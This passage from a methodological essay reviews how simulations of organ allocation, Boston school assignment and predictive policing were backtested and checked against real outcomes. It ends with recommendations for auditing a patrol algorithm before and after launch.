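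This is good evidence that a simulator needs to include refusals, but weaker evidence for the particular rule Zhang and colleagues used. They chose the formula for the chance of acceptance themselves rather than estimating it from recorded offers. Another rule with a similar refusal rate might have done just as well.

SRTR's *KIPA2024_01 Simulation Analysis Report* (Weaver, Wood and Pyke, 2024), prepared for the US kidney and pancreas committees, compared nine combinations of rules for accepting organs and for deciding when an organ goes unused. The committees had first listed the questions they wanted to answer with simulations, and the researchers judged each combination by how well it reproduced history on those questions. If no combination was clearly best, they planned to use the simplest. One combination did best for kidneys, although it slightly overestimated how many kidneys hospitals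 would use. None worked well for pancreases, so the researchers advised the committee to evaluate new pancreas policies by other methods. Auditors should be equally willing to tell a city that it can't answer its question with a simulation.

### A period outside the calibration data

Few of these backtests use data separate from the data used to build the model. Kakavand and colleagues estimated and checked their model on the same German registry data. De Ferrante and colleagues estimated acceptance rules from offers made between 2012 and 2019, then tested the simulator on data from 2016 to 2019. Weaver and colleagues planned to set aside 20% of donors for the final comparison, which guards against fitting the quirks of individual donors, but all the donors came from the same three years.

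Shin and colleagues also tested the lung model on another period, using patients and donors from 2016 without recalibrating it, and the fit was much worse. The simulation removed 768 patients without a transplant, compared with 543 in reality, an error of 41%. Of those removed, 276 died in the simulation, compared with 163 in reality. The simulated number of transplants was still only about 3% too low.

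They attribute the gap to a change of policy, because lungs went first to patients in the donor's local service area until late 2017. That may be right, but the old policy also covered most of 2017, when simulated deaths were only about 5% too low. Since 2017 was a calibration year and 2016 was not, some of the gap could come from fitting the model too closely to the calibration period. Rerunning the 2016 simulation with the old allocation rule would help separate the two explanations. Without that test, the close match for 2017 to 2019 is weak evidence of how the model would perform under a new policy.

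### Five recommendations from organ allocation

Wood, Weaver and colleagues (2024), in *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system*, give five recommendations:

1. Define the questions, including the graphs or figures that will answer them.
2. Design each part of the model for those questions. If the question is about very ill patients, for example, the acceptance rule should take account of how ill a patient is.
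3. Compare the parts, separately and together, with a recent period and report the results.
4. Use those results to set limits on what readers may conclude.
5. Stay close to the observed system, because confidence falls as the simulation moves away from it.

Wood, Weaver and colleagues hold that a simulation of a new policy shows what would have happened in a past period if the policy had been in force then, and is not a forecast. SRTR's studies therefore normally change only the allocation policy. The researchers give two reasons for this. Nobody can reliably predict future donors, patients and technologies, and changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which of them caused a result.

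The same approach suits a patrol audit. An auditor could conclude that PredPol would have produced a larger racial gap than hot spot policing in 2019, but not that it will do so in 2029. The auditor should compare simulations of both systems, because if simulated PredPol were compared with the real patrols of 2019, the simulation's errors would affect only one side. Weaver and Pyke add that SRTR has often relied on the direction of a simulated change but not its size. Checking a forecast after a real change of rules is a separate test.

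### Whether to change the behavioural assumptions

Keeping behaviour fixed can cause errors. Blandon, Karp and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing LSAM's ability to account for changes in organ donation* that LSAM has predicted the direction of changes in transplants and unused livers but often overestimated their size. They think this is partly because its users assume donation rates and hospitals' choices will stay the same. So they ran one-year simulations with more donors and with new acceptance rules, under which hospitals took more livers from nearby donors and from donors whose hearts had stopped. More donors led to more transplants and fewer deaths. The new acceptance rules also had the expected effects, but these were much weaker. Blandon and colleagues concluded that LSAM can account for such changes and that future analyses should do so.

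Wood, Weaver and colleagues objected that Blandon and colleagues had added donors without making them older or including more whose hearts had stopped, although both trends were under way. Blandon and colleagues also had not updated the waiting list, and they had changed numbers in the acceptance formula without justifying the size of the changes or explaining why the rest of the formula would still hold. Wood, Weaver and colleagues would instead build new inputs from recent records, estimate a new acceptance rule from recent offers, and check whether it predicts those offers better.

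The objection about amounts is strong because small changes to the formula can have large effects. If patients accept 2% of offers, adding 0.5 to *b*₀ raises this to about 3.3%. The chance that at least one of 20 patients accepts an organ then rises from 33% to 48%, so if the auditor chose 0.5 without evidence, the result depends largely on that choice.

But Blandon and colleagues are right that fixed behaviour is also an assumption. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* points out that LSAM's acceptance rule comes from a time when hospitals shared livers less widely, so it may overstate their reluctance to accept distant ones. Wider sharing could change that reluctance. De Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out any such response to a new policy.

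The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Weaver and Pyke had already suggested running simulations with hospitals that give distance a lot of weight, hospitals that don't, and hospitals that follow the historical rule, which falls in between. An auditor can follow both sides by keeping behaviour fixed in the main comparison, updating it where recent data exist, and presenting guesses about future behaviour separately as a range. If the preferred system changes within that range, the city should know that its choice depends on a guess about how hospitals will behave.

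### When the records come from the loop itself

Backtests are harder in policing because the records used to check a model come from the feedback loop under study. In the Baltimore simulation, recorded crimes were also the inputs, so a match between simulated and recorded crime would show nothing. Even a model that generates its own crimes can match the records and still be wrong about where crime happens.

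Suppose the police record 70 crimes a month in area A and 40 in area B, and the only officer patrols A. In an equal-crime model, each area has 100 crimes, residents report 40% of them, and the officer finds half of the unreported crimes in A. In an unequal-crime model, A has 175 crimes and B has 100, residents again report 40%, and the officer finds no unreported crimes. Both models reproduce the records exactly, but the difference between the areas comes from the patrol in the equal-crime model and from real crime in the other.

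Testing the models on a later year won't distinguish them if the officer stays in A, because both will again predict 70 and 40. A model can therefore pass the last check in the table without being right about the feedback. More police records of the same kind won't help either, so the auditor needs data that depend less on where officers go.

Residents' reports are the easiest to get if the department stores them separately from crimes officers found. The equal-crime model predicts 40 reports from each area, and the unequal-crime model predicts 70 from A and 40 from B. This comparison works only if residents of both areas are equally willing to report crime. A victim survey like Bogotá's avoids that assumption if it has enough respondents in each area.

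Hospital records can reveal assaults that never reached the police, but only those that led to treatment. Insurers often require a police report for a theft, so insurance claims can miss the same crimes as police files. For drug offences, the auditor could use a survey like the one in the Oakland study. If the auditor has already used any of these sources to set the model's crime or reporting rates, agreement with the same figures doesn't count as a test.

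Past changes in patrols can also help if they happened for reasons unrelated to crime. If the officer spent a month in B because a colleague there was ill, the equal-crime model predicts 40 recorded crimes in A and 70 in B, while the unequal-crime model still predicts 70 and 40. One month in two areas would prove little, since crime varies by chance, but a department's duty rosters may contain hundreds of such changes. Comparing the models against these changes is probably the easiest way to test the feedback itself, because the department already has the data.

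## Comparing forecasts with what happened after a change

A model can pass a backtest and still forecast badly, because the people who built it already knew how the past period turned out. Forecasting the effects of a new rule and then comparing the forecast with the outcome is a harder test, and researchers rarely get the chance to run it. The best example is a school-assignment reform in Boston, and there are two more in organ allocation. No policing simulation appears to have been tested this way, but researchers can check some of the simulations' assumptions against studies of real patrols and predictions.

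### Boston's new school-assignment plan

Until 2013, Boston had three school zones. A family could apply to any elementary school in its zone, any other school within a mile and a few citywide ones. The city wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to save money on buses. It asked the economists Parag Pathak and Peng Shi to simulate several alternatives and used their results in choosing a plan that began in 2014. The new plan gives each family its own list, mainly schools within a mile and the nearest ones with good test results. Most children enter the system in one of two kindergarten grades, K1 or K2. The average K1 applicant lost 16 options, kept 9 and gained 2 or 3, and the change for K2 was about as large.

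Families rank the schools they want, and an algorithm assigns places using priorities and lottery numbers. Nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, so past rankings are good evidence of what families want. Pathak and Shi (2017), in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, describe a model in which each family has a score for each school:

score = *V* + random taste, where *V* = the school's general appeal + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

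Each *x* is a fact about the family and the school, such as the distance between them or whether a sibling already goes there. The chance that a family ranks school *j* first is then

exp(*Vⱼ*) / Σ exp(*Vₗ*),

where the sum runs over every school on the family's list. The researchers estimated each *β* from earlier rankings. In the 2013 estimates, having a sibling at a school multiplied the odds of preferring it to an otherwise identical school by about eight.

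To forecast 2014, the program drew a set of applicants based on previous years, generated each family's ten highest-ranked schools and ran the city's assignment algorithm. It repeated this with 1,000 sets of applicants. A more complicated version, in which similar families could differ in how much they cared about distance or test scores, gave almost the same results.

### Forecasts published in advance

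Pathak and Shi published their forecasts and plan of analysis, *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, in January 2014, before families submitted their rankings. They therefore couldn't try several models and report only the one that happened to fit. They also made their modelling decisions before officials could tell them how the first year was going, which might have influenced those decisions.

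They know of only one similar exercise with this kind of model, Daniel McFadden's 1970s forecasts of ridership on BART, San Francisco's rapid transit system. Those forecasts were quite accurate, but McFadden later wrote that his team had been lucky, given how uncertain the estimates were.

Pathak and Shi also made forecasts with a much simpler rule that needs no estimation. Under this rule, families prefer a child's current school, then a sibling's school, then a language programme if the child is learning English. They choose among the remaining schools by test-score tier and then by distance. Boston's school officials had used similar ideas in their own analysis, according to the 2018 version of *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, so the rule is a fair stand-in for what the city might have done without the choice model. Pathak and Shi expected the choice model to beat this rule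 consistently.

### The results for both grades

The forecasts covered three outcomes in each of 14 neighbourhoods. The first was access, meaning a child's chance of a place at a school in the top two tiers if the family ranked those schools first. The other two were the average distance to the assigned school and the number of children without a place after the first round. The table gives the errors, first for the published forecasts and then for forecasts that used the families who actually applied in 2014.

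| Grade and outcome | Simple rule | Choice model | Simple rule, real applicants | Choice model, real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 access (percentage points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 |
| K1 distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| K1 children without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| K2 access (percentage points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 |
| K2 distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| K2 children without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

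Each figure combines the errors in all 14 neighbourhoods. Pathak and Shi call it the root mean squared error, but their formula leaves out the averaging that the name implies. The figures are therefore safer to use for comparing the models than as estimates of the typical error in one neighbourhood.

The choice model was clearly better than the simple rule for K1. For K2 it was slightly worse on two of the three outcomes, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Its 95% ranges also understated its errors, since the real figure for K2 access fell within them in only 5 of the 14 neighbourhoods.

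A backtest had suggested the opposite. When the researchers used 2012 data to predict 2013, the choice model's error for K2 access was 5, and all 14 neighbourhoods fell within its range. The simple rule's error was 31. The rules were the same in both years, and other conditions were similar.

### Who applied and how they chose

Much of the error came from wrong forecasts of who would apply. The researchers had misunderstood how the district recorded children moving up a grade, so they expected 1,482 K2 applicants who were already in the school system, but there were 2,051. Applications from new families had been rising, yet only 1,875 applied for K2 instead of the forecast 2,196, and 2,313 for K1 instead of 2,652. Another office had changed its English test, so 14.6% of K2 applicants counted as English learners instead of the expected 30.8%.

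The simulated sets of applicants varied far too little to allow for such errors. The number of K2 applicants already in the system had a standard deviation of 30 across these sets, so the forecast missed by about 19 standard deviations. But the racial make-up of the applicants was within 1.5 percentage points of the forecast for every group, so an auditor who checked only racial make-up would have thought the inputs were fine.

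With the real applicants, the choice model's error in the number of children without a place fell by about two-thirds in both grades, and the model did better than the simple rule on every outcome. The simple rule's error for K2 access rose from 13 to 22. Its good result in the published forecasts had come from two mistakes that cancelled out.

Pathak and Shi also re-estimated the choice model from the 2014 rankings to see whether families' preferences had changed. The new estimates didn't reduce the errors for access, which is good evidence that the original model had captured preferences that lasted through the reform.

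The paper gives only secondary importance to its assumption that every family ranks ten schools. That seems right for distance, but not for K2 access. Using the real applicants reduced the error in K2 access only from 15 to 12, and refitting the preferences left it at 13. Using the real length of each family's list then cut it to 7. Access to good schools is also the outcome closest to a fairness measure, so an auditor should not dismiss this assumption.

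The model was much better at predicting totals than individual choices. Even when given the real applicants, it got 54% of K1 families' first choices wrong, compared with 59% for the simple rule. But matching the real distribution of first choices across schools would require moving only about 20% of the model's choices, compared with 41% of the simple rule's. An audit of a whole system depends mostly on the totals.

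Boston was a favourable case because the researchers had detailed rankings from thousands of families, and the reform mainly changed which schools families could rank. They also calculated the "actual" outcomes using the previous year's number of school places, which removed another possible source of error. A patrol audit has no comparable record of what offenders or officers would choose.

### Would better forecasts have changed the choice of plan?

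To test whether the errors would change the ranking of the options, Pathak and Shi compared eight plans in pairs on the three outcomes in every neighbourhood. They could not observe outcomes under the plans Boston had rejected, so they checked the comparisons against the choice model run with 2014 applicants and preferences. Running the model with 2013 applicants and preferences reversed 16% of the comparisons. The simple rule reversed 32%, and guessing would have reversed half. With 2014 applicants and 2013 preferences, the model reversed only 5%.

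In the neighbourhood of Allston-Brighton, the plan that Boston chose had a K1 access figure of 96% when simulated with the 2013 applicants, the third best of the eight plans. With the 2014 applicants and preferences, the figure was 78%, the second worst. Pathak and Shi accept that the city might have chosen differently with a better forecast of who would apply. In their 2018 version, they recommend trying a range of such inputs and reporting whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

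### Two changes in organ allocation

From June 2013, a US policy called Share 35 gave very ill liver patients priority across a wider region, ahead of less urgent patients near the donor. *Liver Simulated Allocation Modeling* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared projections from LSAM, the liver simulator, with records from the year before and the year after the change. LSAM correctly predicted that hospitals would accept more livers and discard fewer, that more livers would travel between areas, and that the waiting-list death rate would fall. But it overestimated the increase in sharing and the number of deaths, and underestimated the number of transplants.

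These correct directions depend on one another, because if hospitals discard fewer livers, they will normally do more transplants, and fewer patients will die waiting. Still, a forecast of no change would have been wrong on all of them, so LSAM did add some information.

The evidence from lungs is weaker. In November 2017, US lung policy replaced local service areas with priority for patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor. The thoracic simulator, using 6,386 patients from 2009 to 2011, had predicted no overall change in transplant rates or deaths on the waiting list. *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing* (2020) compared this forecast with records for 7,601 patients from the years before and after the change and found it correct. Both rates were higher than simulated, because donation had increased and the patients were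 different.

The simulator had also predicted more transplants for patients with pulmonary fibrosis and for those with high priority scores, and fewer for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. None of these changes appeared. A forecast of no change would therefore have matched the simulator overall and been more accurate for the subgroups.

### Why subgroup errors matter most

A fairness audit measures differences between groups, so a forecast can be correct overall and still be useless for the audit. Suppose a simulation predicts that police will stop 10% of residents in each of two equally large groups, and they actually stop 14% of one and 6% of the other. The overall forecast of 10% is right, but the predicted gap is zero and the real gap is 8 percentage points.

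Gaps between groups are also harder to measure than overall averages. If two groups each make up half of a sample and vary equally, the standard error of the gap is twice that of the overall average. If one group makes up only 10% of the sample, the standard error of the gap is 3.3 times that of the average, and measuring the gap as precisely as the average would take about 11 times as much data. A comparison large enough to check total crime or total arrests may therefore be too small to check racial differences.

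### The Los Angeles trial

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports on trials in Los Angeles and Kent. The Los Angeles trial compared PredPol's maps with analysts' maps on randomly chosen days. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols that followed its maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The R Street Institute points out in *What Works in American Policing Part 6* that several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

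Brantingham and colleagues then used the Los Angeles arrests to test for racial bias. They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of arrests between days when patrols used the algorithm's target areas and days when they used the analysts'. Total arrests in each division were the same or lower on the algorithm days. Officers made more arrests inside the algorithm's target areas than inside the analysts', but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime rate there. That adjustment relies on police crime records, which patrols may already have distorted. The unadjusted number also matters to people who live in the target areas.

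The trial found no significant difference, but it could have missed a real one. In a hypothetical trial with 500 arrests under each method, half of them from one group, the margin of error for the difference in that group's share would be about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 4 points could easily go undetected. The actual trial also compared one set of target areas with another, so it can't show whether both methods led to biased arrests.

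### A change in PredPol's inputs

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2021) studied an unnamed US jurisdiction of over a million people, where PredPol gave officers 24 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol in each district on every shift. On 20 November 2019, the department added residential and commercial burglary to the incident types PredPol used to make its daytime list. PredPol kept generating the old list, but officers no longer saw it. Jabri could therefore compare boxes on the old list before the change, when officers received it, with similar boxes after it, when they didn't, while accounting for boxes that were also on the new list.

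Putting a box on the officers' list reduced serious property and violent crime by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, about 31% of the average for listed boxes. Jabri also found a fall in crime when the eight surrounding boxes were included, so the crime had not simply moved into those boxes, though it could have moved further away. Jabri's 2023 draft also reports a fall in serious property crime.

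This is useful evidence of the deterrence that many patrol simulations leave out, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from almost zero to 5.8 incidents (about 62% of the average), so an auditor who used only the central figure would be overconfident.

The results also suggest that the feedback depends on the type of crime. Traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 1.7, although this increase could have been due to chance. PredPol didn't use traffic incidents in this jurisdiction. If it had, patrols would probably have added to the records used to direct them, much as Lum and Isaac assumed for drug crime in Oakland. For burglary or robbery, deterrence would instead weaken the feedback.

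Arrests for serious violent crime in the listed boxes fell by about 82% for white people but only 8% for Black people. The difference was marginally significant, and clearer when Jabri included the surrounding boxes. The disparity in these arrests grew because police arrested fewer white people, without a clear rise in arrests of Black people. A simulation in which extra patrols only add arrests could not produce this pattern. Black people were also disproportionately likely to be arrested in traffic incidents, where officers have more discretion.

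Jabri had no records of where officers went, so the study measures the effect of a box being on the list, not the effect of an hour of patrol. Reports of gunfire rose in the listed boxes, which suggests that officers were spending time there. The study covers about nine months, so it can't show what would happen to the patrols over several years.

### The leaked predictions

The Markup had the broadest data but much less information about what police did. It ranked the census areas in each of its 38 jurisdictions by number of PredPol predictions. In 32 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the population in the top 5% of areas than in the whole jurisdiction. The same was true of white residents in only 8. Across all areas, the relationship was fairly weak. The number of predictions had a typical correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of residents and −0.26 with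 the white share.

This supports the claim from Oakland that PredPol can direct police mainly to Black and Latino areas, and it draws on real predictions and a wider range of crimes. But it doesn't show whether those areas also had more crime. PredPol's chief executive said that their residents reported crime at a higher rate. We can't check either possibility with the leaked predictions, because they don't include the true number of crimes or the reporting rates.

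The Markup also sent over 100 requests for police records. Eleven departments supplied arrest data, and their arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. Officers may have ignored many of the predictions, so the equal rates don't show that the predictions had no effect. In Los Angeles, an official review found that officers spent less than a minute at most predicted locations and over an hour at some others.

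| Claim from simulations | Los Angeles trial | Jabri | The Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions fall mainly on Black and Latino areas | Not tested | Not tested | Supported in most jurisdictions |
| The algorithm changes who police arrest | No significant difference from analysts' maps | Some evidence of a wider racial gap | Can't separate its effect |
| Patrols reduce crime in target areas | Supported | Supported, size uncertain | Not tested |
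| Patrols add minor offences to the records | Not tested | Weak support from traffic incidents | Not tested |
| Patrols grow more concentrated over years | Too short | Too short | Testable in part |

The Markup's data could partly test the last claim because the predictions are dated and, for some cities, cover almost three years. A researcher could plot the share of predictions that went to the most-targeted areas each month. A steady rise would match the Baltimore simulation, in which PredPol's patrols grew more uneven over time. The researcher would still need independent crime data to tell whether feedback or a real change in crime had caused the rise.

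### What to do before and after launch

A city can prepare for a much better test than any of these. Before launch, the auditor should publish the forecasts and the code, and specify which data will be used to check the forecasts. The forecasts should give a range for each group and month. The city also needs to require officers' visit logs in its contract with the vendor. The Markup asked for such logs, and nearly every department refused.

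The auditor should publish at least two simple forecasts alongside the simulation. One could assume that last year's patrols, stops and racial gaps will continue unchanged, and the other could follow the department's current hot spot map. If the simulation is no more accurate than these, the city has little reason to rely on it for the next decision.

It also helps if the old system keeps running in the background, as PredPol did in Jabri's study. This takes few resources and shows where the old system would have sent patrols on the same day. But the new system would influence the records that both use, so some districts, preferably chosen at random, should stay on the old method for at least a year.

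When the results arrive, the auditor should rerun the original model with the real inputs, such as the number of officers on duty. Suppose the forecast gap was 2 patrol hours per 100 residents, the real gap is 5, and the model gives 4 with the real inputs. Wrong inputs then account for 2 hours of the 3-hour error, and the model's rules, including its assumptions about behaviour, account for the other hour. Next, the auditor can replace those assumptions one at a time, for instance by using the visit logs instead of assuming that officers always follow the map.

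Inputs are sometimes hard to separate from behavioural responses. Pathak and Shi treated the number of applicants as an input, but they couldn't tell whether fewer new families applied because Boston had fewer young children or because more families chose other schools, which would be a behavioural response. The problem is worse in policing, where recorded crime depends partly on the patrols. An auditor who entered the new crime records as an input would hide the feedback that the audit was meant to test.

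The city should decide in advance what would make it pause the system. It should pause if the system causes harm, for example if the racial gap in stops is a fifth larger than in the districts still using the old method, even if the simulation predicted that gap correctly. It should also pause if results keep falling outside the forecast's published range, because the city then no longer has good evidence that the system is safe, even if nothing bad has happened yet.

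A trigger that is too sensitive will cause false alarms. If the gap has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its upper limit each month even when the forecast is correct, it has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Requiring the gap to exceed the limit two months in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm that year to under 1% if the months are independent. In practice they won't be, because a neighbourhood with unusually many patrols in May will often have them in June too. The auditor can estimate the real rate of false alarms by applying the trigger to the simulated runs before launch.

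Pausing the system doesn't undo earlier feedback, because the old hot spot maps would now use records that the algorithm helped to produce. The department should label every crime as reported or detected from the first day, so that it can leave out the detected ones if it has to go back to the old maps.
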